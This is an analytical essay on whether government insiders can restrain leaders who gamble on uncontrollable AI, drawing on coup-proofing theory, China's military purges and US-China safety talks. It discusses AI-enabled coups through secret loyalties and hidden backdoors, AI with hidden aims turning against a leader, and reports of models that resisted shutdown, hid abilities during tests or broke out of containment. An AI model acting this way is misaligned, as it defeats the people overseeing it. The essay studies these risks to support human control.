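Leaders may behave more carefully if they expect insiders to punish them later. This works for gambles a leader could survive, such as a foreign adventure or a limited loss of control over AI. The prospect of punishment adds almost no deterrence when failure would kill everyone, because the leader already stands to lose everything. If an AI system caused a serious but limited disaster, insiders could use the disaster as grounds to remove the leader before a second gamble, much as Khrushchev's colleagues used the Cuban missile crisis against him.

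The new leaders were not especially cautious, and they greatly expanded the Soviet nuclear arsenal. According to *Coup d´état in KGB style* (Sniegon and Pivovarov, 2024), Brezhnev also weakened the checks on power that Khrushchev had introduced, to strengthen his own position. He stayed in office until he died in 1982.

### How leaders keep insiders apart

Political scientists use the term coup-proofing for measures that stop insiders from combining against a leader. Svolik (2012) explains why leaders can take such measures. A dictator has to share power with the elite, but no court can enforce that bargain, so the elite's only real protection is the threat to rebel. Rebellion is dangerous and may fail, and insiders often cannot tell whether the leader is taking more than the agreed share of power. A leader who gets away with enough small power grabs can become too strong for anyone to remove.

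Cheung (2024), in *Trajectories of Authoritarian Consolidation*, studied the steps that 386 authoritarian leaders took to consolidate power between 1946 and 2004, and argues that each step makes bolder ones possible. One example is Mahathir Mohamad of Malaysia, whose party had strong rules and a collective leadership. From the mid-1980s he made personal appointments, changed the party's rules and created other channels for making policy. By the late 1990s he could depose his own deputy. Insiders facing such a leader may never see a single step that seems worth rebelling over.

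Purges are usually noticed, and they can provoke the coup they are meant to prevent. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, who was abroad. The army refused to obey the replacement, and within 17 hours it had seized the main state buildings and arrested Sharif. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, recounts this case and asks why any dictator would take the risk.

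Sudduth argues that dictators purge when a coup is temporarily unlikely to succeed. In her model, *p*₁ is the chance that a coup would succeed now, and *p*₂ is the chance that it would succeed later if the dictator did nothing. A purge of strength *c* reduces the later chance to *p*₂/(1 + *c*). Insiders will tolerate the purge as long as this reduced chance is no lower than *p*₁, because rebelling immediately would give them no better chance of success.

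Suppose a coup would have a 10 per cent chance of success today and a 40 per cent chance next year. The dictator can purge until next year's chance is also 10 per cent, and the insiders will put up with it. The dictator can then give them much less to prevent a coup. If everything the regime has to share out is worth 1, and a successful coup would be worth 0.8 to the insiders, the dictator would have to give them 0.32 next year without the purge but only 0.08 with it.

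Sudduth tested the theory by collecting data on military purges under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003, and found strong support for it. Her evidence includes signs that leaders who take power in a coup often dismiss rivals, and even the people who helped them, in the months afterwards, when few officers are ready to try another coup.

Her model suggests a danger for the insider strategy that she does not discuss. In the example, the dictator gains 0.8 × (*p*₂ − *p*₁) from the purge, so the gain is largest when insiders are weak now but getting stronger. A campaign that wins over one official at a time creates this situation. If it would raise next year's chance of a successful coup from 15 to 40 per cent while today's stayed at 10, the gain from a purge would rise from 0.04 to 0.24. A warning that reaches all the insiders at once gives the leader less time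 to purge them.

Leaders can also divide insiders without dismissing anyone. Many keep a separate guard or security service to watch the army, so officers planning a coup would have to win over or fight that force too. The equivalent in AI is a second laboratory that reports directly to the leader. Its director has a strong incentive to expose doubts among the first laboratory's staff, and can take over the work if they refuse to do it. Surveillance of insiders' messages and meetings also makes the leader more likely to find out if someone approaches them with a warning.

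Secrecy between teams keeps insiders from learning that there is anything to object to. During the Manhattan Project, most workers who enriched uranium at Oak Ridge did not know they were helping to build a bomb. An AI project could similarly separate the people who train a system from those who test it and those who plan its use. A tester might see an alarming result without knowing that officers were about to give the system control of weapons.

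A leader who separates the teams has fewer people who can see a disaster coming, and one who promotes for loyalty gets the silent advisers whom Frantz and Ezrow describe. Coup-proofing can therefore make an AI project more dangerous even if it leaves the laboratory's safety rules unchanged.

### China's high command in 2025 and 2026

In 2012 Svolik could cite China as a dictatorship that changed its leaders regularly under established rules. China has since abolished presidential term limits, and observers expect Xi Jinping to secure a fourth term as party leader in 2027. He has also removed most of the armed forces' top officers.

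The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, commands the Chinese military. The current commission had seven members when it took office in 2022. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, one of the commission's two vice-chairmen, and several other senior officers. In January 2026 the authorities announced investigations into the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, whom The Straits Times describes as a close ally of Xi, and into Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. Zhang lost his seat on the commission in August, according to CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026), and in September the leadership decided to expel Zhang and Liu from the party.

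The party confirmed 33 expulsions on 29 October, according to *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (Mann, 2026). By then only two of the commission's seven seats were filled, one by Xi and the other by General Zhang Shengmin. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reports that Zhang also helps run the military's internal discipline. The most senior remaining officer whom a foreigner might want to warn is therefore one of those responsible for catching disloyal officers.

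Outsiders know very little about why this happened. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reports that investigators found Zhang and Liu had formed cliques, been disloyal to the party and taken huge bribes for promotions. These were the first official details in eight months, and they include no dates, sums or names of people who paid. In January, The Wall Street Journal reported an internal allegation that Zhang had passed nuclear secrets to the United States, but Xinhua's account doesn't mention it.

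The official explanation may be largely true, since the sale of promotions was a real problem in the Chinese military. Xi may also have feared a rival group or disagreed with the generals about policy. Sudduth's theory suggests that he acted because he felt secure, but an honest campaign against corruption would look much the same from outside. No public evidence connects the removals with AI or shows that either general was more cautious than Xi.

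Whatever the reasons, the removals make the insider strategy harder to use in China. Zhang Youxia and Liu had both fought against Vietnam, and few serving Chinese officers have seen combat. If combat experience does make officers more cautious, Xi has lost two of the people most likely to take a warning seriously. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported that many of the replacements seemed by August to be in acting or unconfirmed posts. An officer waiting for confirmation has a reason not to object.

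Purges may also slightly weaken a leader's hold on insiders. If even a close ally of Xi can fall, loyalty no longer guarantees safety, and selectorate theory implies that a leader must offer anxious supporters more to keep them. But their anxiety helps restrain the leader only if they can act on it together, and people who have just watched their colleagues disappear will be slow to confide in one another.

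### Replacing insiders with AI

A leader who purges insiders replaces them with other people, who may in time become just as hard to manage. AI could let the leader do without many such people. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that no government can antagonise its security forces too much, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while someone else did. Automated forces would weaken that check, and a government could also use AI to predict and stop unrest before it became a threat.

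Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry about three developments in their Forethought study of AI-enabled coups. AI systems could be openly loyal to the head of an institution, whatever that person ordered. They could have secret loyalties that somebody built in and others fail to detect. Or a small group could have sole access to systems that are far better than anyone else's at tasks such as planning, designing weapons or hacking. A leader who already holds office needs only the first. An AI system that obeyed the leader in everything would fire on a crowd or start a dangerous training run, where a soldier or a scientist might refuse.

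The leader can keep the project going by replacing only some of the insiders. In the earlier example, suppose the project stops only if six of ten essential jobs stop, and each insider thinks each colleague has an even chance of refusing. With ten human insiders, one who refuses has a 50 per cent chance that enough others will also refuse to stop the project. If AI systems take over three of the jobs, six of the remaining seven people must refuse, and the chance falls to 11 per cent. If AI takes over four, everyone left must refuse, and the chance is 3 per cent. If AI takes over five, the remaining people cannot stop the project.

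Insiders therefore lose most of their power well before AI can do all of their work. Researchers could be among the first, because their project may automate AI research itself. An insider who plans to object has a strong reason to do it early.

A leader whose military is run by AI systems would still depend heavily on the few engineers who can change what those systems obey. These engineers would be the new insiders, and the leader would know exactly whom to watch. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that others could take over such systems through political subversion, cyberattacks, hidden backdoors or instructions that an insider slips in.

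Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, that auditors check the systems for secret loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most powerful systems. Insiders could demand these rules while a leader still needs their help. The rules would be a smaller demand than cancelling a project, and would also protect the insiders' own positions.

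Replacing people with AI also exposes the leader to the AI's failures. A comment on the LessWrong version of the Forethought study argues that anyone who uses AI to seize power in a coup has to trust it with that power and cannot easily use humans to control it, which makes things very easy for an AI system with its own aims. The same applies to a leader who replaces generals with AI.

Suppose each of ten officers has a 5 per cent chance of being disloyal, and overthrowing the leader takes six. If their loyalties are independent, the chance that at least six are disloyal is about three in a million. Ten copies of one AI model are likely to share the same faults. If the model has a 5 per cent chance of having a hidden aim that would turn it against the leader, the chance that all ten copies have it is also 5 per cent. Real officers influence one another, so three in a million is too low, but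 copies of a model are still much more likely to turn against the leader together.

This gives even a selfish leader a reason to keep people in important posts, but it may not persuade one who fears them. A leader who sees a 10 per cent chance of a coup by the generals may prefer a 5 per cent chance of betrayal by an AI system, especially if engineers keep reporting that the system has passed its tests.

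### Dividing a government that has nuclear weapons

Making officers more willing to refuse orders could affect orders that have nothing to do with AI. Nuclear forces are supposed to fire whenever the legitimate authority orders it and never otherwise. Officers who question orders make an unauthorised or reckless launch less likely, but they may also lead a rival to doubt that the country would retaliate, which could tempt the rival to strike in a crisis. The country's leader might respond by giving local commanders more freedom to launch, or by automating part of the decision. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system in the 1980s to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. If a campaign to keep people in control of AI led a leader to give AI a role in launching nuclear weapons, it would badly undermine its own aim.

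The coup of August 1991 shows how confused nuclear command can become. The plotters cut Gorbachev off at his holiday house in Crimea, where he had the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear strike. The defence minister, one of the plotters, had another. By some later accounts, the heads of the air force, the navy and the missile forces agreed among themselves to ignore any nuclear order from the plotters. That was probably their safest choice, but no foreign government could have counted on it.

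Outsiders also cannot be sure that the cautious people will win once a government splits. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev and Khrushchev* quotes Arnold Horelick, a RAND specialist on Soviet affairs, who saw the moves against Khrushchev in 1964 and Gorbachev in 1991 as right-wing coups against a more liberal leader. A foreign campaign could weaken a leader and leave the country's nuclear weapons to someone more willing to use them.

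Democracies have had milder versions of this problem. In August 1974, in the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency, the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the White House. In October 2020 and January 2021 Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, telephoned his Chinese counterpart to say that the United States was not about to attack. Milley later testified that civilian officials knew about the calls, but Donald Trump wrote in 2023 that in earlier times the punishment would have been death. Both men may have made war less likely, but they also cast doubt on who was in charge, and a frightened rival could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

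Pressure from insiders can also make a leader start the AI project sooner. Suppose a leader values success at 1 and both disaster and removal from office at 0. Starting now carries a 20 per cent chance of disaster, and another year of safety work would reduce that to 10 per cent. A secure leader should wait, because a 90 per cent chance of success is better than 80. But if the leader sees a 30 per cent chance of being removed by insiders during that year, waiting gives only a 63 per cent chance of success (0.7 × 0.9). In this example, starting now is better for the leader whenever the chance of removal is above about 11 per cent.

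Insiders who want another year of safety work should therefore try to convince the leader that he or she will not lose office by waiting. That is especially hard during a military crisis, when a request for delay can look like treason. It is easier if the request would not change the chain of command over nuclear weapons.

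## American and Chinese contacts on loss of control in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, Americans and Chinese discussed loss of control at scientists' meetings, during a visit to China by three American researchers, and in talks between the two governments. These contacts were public knowledge, so nobody was using them to reach insiders without a leader's knowledge. But they give some idea of how seriously people near Xi Jinping and Donald Trump take the danger, and whether either leader would gamble.

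### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both Western computer scientists, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in England in October 2023. The group met in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares the meetings with the Pugwash conferences, which he credits with influencing several arms control treaties. He edits the magazine of the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, so he is not a neutral judge.

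Some of the signatories build the systems they are worried about. Zhang Peng, who runs the Chinese AI company Zhipu, and the head of research at ByteDance both signed the Beijing statement, and an Anthropic researcher signed the one from Venice. The Beijing statement called for a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves on their own, seek power or deceive their creators. The scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials, who the organisers said were enthusiastic.

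The Shanghai statement went further, because by then there was more evidence. It said that some AI systems already have the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists these as two of three conditions for loss of control. The scientists wanted governments to require developers to test and monitor advanced systems, and they wanted countries to agree on verifiable "red lines" that no AI system may cross. They again took their statement to senior Chinese officials and to technology executives. The organisers do not name the officials or describe their response.

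The dialogues are comparable to Pugwash in the access they provide, but the persuasion worked differently. American scientists needed several years to win over a sceptical Soviet delegation at Pugwash, whereas Yao and Zhang were worried enough about AI to help start the dialogues. The meetings are therefore poor evidence that foreigners can convince insiders who doubt the danger. They do give Chinese scientists who are already worried a joint statement, signed by famous foreigners, to show to officials.

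### Three Americans in Shanghai and Beijing

In April 2026 three Americans went to China to talk about loss of control. They were Steven Kelly, a retired FBI agent who worked on cybersecurity at the White House; Mark Beall, the first director of AI strategy at the Pentagon's AI centre; and Karson Elmgren, a researcher on China who used to work at OpenAI. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) recounts the trip, which began in Shanghai on 22 April and ended in Beijing six days later.

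They spoke at a conference at Fudan University in Shanghai and at another in Beijing. Beall made a philosophical case for restraint, using both Western and Confucian ideas. Elmgren explained how developers could supervise systems too complex for people to oversee alone, for example by using several layers of monitoring and other AI systems as assistants. Kelly presented a method adapted from intelligence agencies, which keep lists of signs that a crisis is coming. His version lists signs that people are starting to lose control of an AI system.

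The practical advice was probably the most useful part, because a Chinese engineer can test a monitoring method or a list of warning signs on a Chinese system without trusting the American who supplied it. Trust was likely to be a problem, since Kelly had spent years at the FBI and Chinese security officials warn experts about foreign intelligence agencies, though it helped that he spoke at public conferences.

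The three also held private meetings with researchers, officials and people from industry. Two weeks after the trip, they judged that there was a basis for structured talks between the two countries, but they did not describe anyone in China who had changed their mind.

### Talks between the governments

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 with AI on the agenda. Officials discussed AI again in September during trade consultations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. At a summit in Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) nonetheless reported no major breakthroughs.

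*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements of the dialogue, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI". Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the dialogue is about AI in general despite its American name.

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes a speech of 10 November in which the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. A week later it was still not public who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).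 Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had recommended in September that the governments settle such details, including which incidents they must report to each other.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate on AI's security risks and make sure AI always stays under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account does not mention this agreement, and neither report mentions a November session of the new dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

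The agreement goes further than Xi and Joe Biden's agreement in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. But the new agreement only restricts what governments allow AI systems to do, and a system could escape from a laboratory before anyone gave it a military task. Bessent did not explain how either country would check on the other.

The incident channel is more relevant to loss of control, provided each government uses it to report escapes from its own laboratories and not just to complain about the other's models. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two countries need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis begins.

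### How close the Chinese scientists are to power

Several of the Chinese scientists at these meetings also helped to create the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, studied it through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. (Elmgren is the same researcher who travelled to China in April 2026.)

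Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Xi has praised his scientific work in a public letter. At a conference in Shanghai in 2024, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people and said it would eliminate us if we did nothing. An elite undergraduate programme named after him has trained people who now work at leading Chinese AI companies, so he may have as much influence through his former students as through officials.

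Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He chaired the committee that wrote ethical norms for AI in 2021, including one on keeping AI under human control. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on a national committee on AI governance and runs an institute in Beijing that seems to test Chinese models for safety. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, is closely connected to the association, though its website does not list her. Her centre at Tsinghua has held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security for years.

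CnAISDA launched in February 2025 at an event alongside an international AI summit in Paris. It is a network of existing bodies, such as Tsinghua University and research groups under the industry ministry, and its listed address and telephone number are Tsinghua's. When Singer and colleagues wrote about it in mid-2025, it mainly represented China abroad and advised the government. It didn't appear to test AI models itself, although some of its members did. Its leaders' claim to have government support is credible, but their exact relationship with the government is unclear.

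One surprising member is a centre for industrial development with little experience of AI. Singer and colleagues think it may be there to argue for economic growth against the members who care most about safety.

Evangelista asked whether Chinese scientists have the kind of access that Soviet scientists had. These four clearly have some. Academics often advise senior Chinese leaders, and the party closely controls universities, whose presidents are generally party officials. As advisers, all four can warn the leadership, but their resignation would not stop a training run. The engineers who could stop one mostly work for companies, and the dialogues have reached only a few of them.

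Almost no serving military officers appear in these contacts. The International Dialogues on AI Safety list professors, executives and former politicians among their participants, but nobody in a military post. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren do not mention meeting any officers either. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel at Fu's centre, comes closest to offering an officer's view. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), he supports a channel for AI crises with clear rules about when to use it.

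Zhou's job is to talk to foreigners about security, so his remarks are weak evidence of what serving commanders think. We therefore have no direct evidence that Chinese officers are more cautious about AI than Xi is. After the purges of 2025 and 2026, those officers have good reason to keep any doubts to themselves.

### Loss of control in Chinese official documents

Chinese officials have written about loss of control in increasing detail. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the subject through several sets of rules and guidelines. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese leaders and scientists. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence and chose these statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they are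 not a balanced sample.

| Date | Document or occasion | Position on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Ethical norms from the science ministry | AI should always be under human control |
| September 2024 | First AI safety framework | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control |
| September 2025 | Second framework | This could follow a sudden leap in intelligence; preventing loss of control becomes a principle |
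| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | China should keep improving its measures against loss of control |
| September 2026 | Third framework | AI is starting to improve itself, perhaps faster than people can foresee or control |

The third framework also covers industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, hid their abilities during tests or broke out of containment. In two years, the frameworks had gone from describing what a future system might do to describing what current ones had done.

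Some official documents give loss of control less weight than others. In July 2024 the party's leadership set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety, but the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, left loss of control out of his list of six main risks.

In his speech, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency plans to keep AI under human control. The speech matters mainly because an official who raises the subject afterwards is repeating the leader's own policy.

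### Why Beijing talks about losing control

Scientists may have supplied some of these ideas. In March 2024 the Beijing statement warned of AI systems that copy themselves and seek power, and the first framework mentioned both behaviours six months later. In 2026 Xi spoke about human control in words close to those Xue's committee used in 2021. Singer and colleagues think the people around CnAISDA may have influenced an earlier speech by Xi.

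This falls well short of proving that scientists changed the leadership's mind. Researchers in many countries had written about AI systems that copy themselves and seek power, and the framework's drafters could have read their work without meeting any of them. Keeping AI under human control is also an easy principle to accept, particularly for a party that values control. As with Soviet missile defences, there is no public record of what the scientists told the leaders.

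Chinese leaders may have become concerned largely on their own. Their early AI rules were mostly meant to keep politically sensitive material from the public, so they were already used to supervising the technology. Brian Tse of Concordia AI has suggested that later incidents gave them more reason to worry. This explanation fits the third framework better than the first, which came out when there were few incidents to learn from.

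Diplomacy could also explain much of what Chinese leaders say. Xi gave his July speech at an international conference in Shanghai, where 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). China wants to lead a group of countries on AI, and voicing concern about safety makes it look responsible. Singer and colleagues think the government backs CnAISDA mainly to have a part in international discussions.

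A speech to foreign guests does little to separate these three explanations, because Xi might have given it in any of the three cases. A demanding safety rule for Chinese companies would be stronger evidence that the leaders are sincerely worried. Suppose an observer thinks all three explanations are equally likely, and that the chance of such a rule is 60 per cent if the leaders are sincerely worried and 20 per cent if they are only being diplomatic. Seeing the rule would then reduce the probability of mere diplomacy from 33 to 14 per cent. It wouldn't help to decide whether the leaders got their worries from scientists or from events.

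The May 2026 guidelines on agents are a modest example of such a rule. They ask Chinese developers to do extra work, and foreign governments would hardly have noticed if the regulator had not issued them. A ban on releasing models that failed a test for loss of control would be much stronger evidence. The Global Times judged Anthropic by whether it slowed down, and Beijing has not slowed down either.

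All three explanations are probably partly true. Scientists seem the most likely source of the scenario in the first framework, and incidents explain much of the detail in the third. Diplomacy helps explain why Xi raised the subject in front of foreign guests.

Xi's speech could help Chinese insiders even if he did not mean what he said. A scientist who wants to repeat a safety test can quote the speech to a superior, which is much safer than quoting an American. But the speech does little to help people refuse together, because they still don't know how many colleagues would join them.

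### Whether Xi is the gambler

The insider strategy is meant for a leader who understands the danger and wants to go ahead anyway. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, and they advise the United States to avoid provoking a race. If they are right, an American campaign aimed at Xi's generals would be a serious mistake, because it could make him feel threatened and so more willing to gamble. Talking to him directly, as the two governments have begun to do, is safer and may be enough.

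However, a public warning doesn't show how much risk a leader would accept. Xi could have given the same speech whether he would stop at a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe or only at 40 per cent. Xi has pressed hard for faster AI development, and he met the founder of DeepSeek within weeks of the company's breakthrough in January 2025.

It is also difficult to tell whether China is unwilling or unable to race. A United Nations scientific panel estimated in 2026 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. A government with a fifth of its rival's computing power can call for restraint without giving up much, and it might change its position if it caught up.

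Xi could be sincerely afraid and still race, because in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a country that is behind has little reason to stop alone. His advisers would then need some sign of American restraint to change his mind.

The contacts with Chinese scientists are still worth keeping. Xi's views may change, and China will eventually have another leader. Trust takes years to build, as it did at the Pugwash conferences, so contacts begun in the middle of a crisis would come too late.

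### How Washington looks from Beijing

A Chinese official following American news in the autumn of 2026 could easily have concluded that Trump was the leader who would gamble on uncontrollable AI. The Associated Press reported that on 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Later that month he agreed with Xi to set up the incident channel, but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In October he announced an AI task force. By early November he had told Reuters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. In Shenzhen on 19 November he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

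Trump's view of the danger seems to have shifted over those two months, but he still wanted to stay ahead of China. Someone who calls the danger a hoax thinks the risk is tiny, so he isn't knowingly gambling. Good evidence from people he trusts might be enough to change his mind, as with the leader in an earlier example who relied on flattering briefings. His softer tone in November suggests that his view can change a little. If he came to believe in the danger and still put staying ahead of China first, the strategy of warning insiders would suit his case much better.

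Bessent may be the most important American insider for this purpose. He speaks for Trump on AI in the talks with China, and Kelly, Beall and Elmgren mention a Wall Street Journal account of an effort within the administration to monitor risks that include runaway AI systems. But after the Shenzhen meeting Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He sounds like the general in the earlier example, who takes the danger seriously but would race as long as the rival did.

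The evidence of caution in the American laboratories is far better. On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted to stop training. No foreign government had to persuade them, because they had worked with the systems and seen the test results.

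These employees are hard to replace, which gives them some power over their companies but less over the government. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can show the government a new model up to 30 days before release, and ruled out any compulsory licence. Officials alarmed by what they see therefore can't use the scheme to block the release. The order also put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, and gave only a consultative role to the standards institute that employs the government's specialist AI testers.

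Three days later Trump signed a memorandum that orders the government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how it uses their products. A company whose staff refuse to support a dangerous military use could lose its contract to a competitor with fewer objections. That competitor would be the American counterpart of the second laboratory, and the option of switching to it weakens the premise that a leader cannot get around reluctant insiders.

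Chinese scientists have tried to reach the American public too. On 29 April 2026, the day after Kelly, Beall and Elmgren left Beijing, Zeng and Xue appeared on a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders about the existential threat of AI. Zeng said nobody had scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to rule out catastrophe, or a practical method for doing so. Xue said existing international agreements on AI were too fragmented to work well.

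Trump does not depend on Sanders, a political opponent, for anything, so the panel could influence Trump only through voters and Congress. That is how American scientists eventually got heard on missile defence. Americans also have the same reason to distrust two scientists with close ties to the Chinese government that Chinese officials have to distrust American warnings.

They and their colleagues give the same warning at home, which counts in their favour. Zeng told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that superintelligence might see people as people see ants, and Yao spoke of elimination to an audience in Shanghai. Scientists who depend on a government that wants rapid AI development take some risk by saying this, and they would have little reason to do so if they only wanted to slow down the Americans.

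Even so, American researchers already say publicly most of what Chinese scientists could tell Americans about the danger. A visible delay to a Chinese project would help cautious American officials more than another warning from Zeng or Yao.
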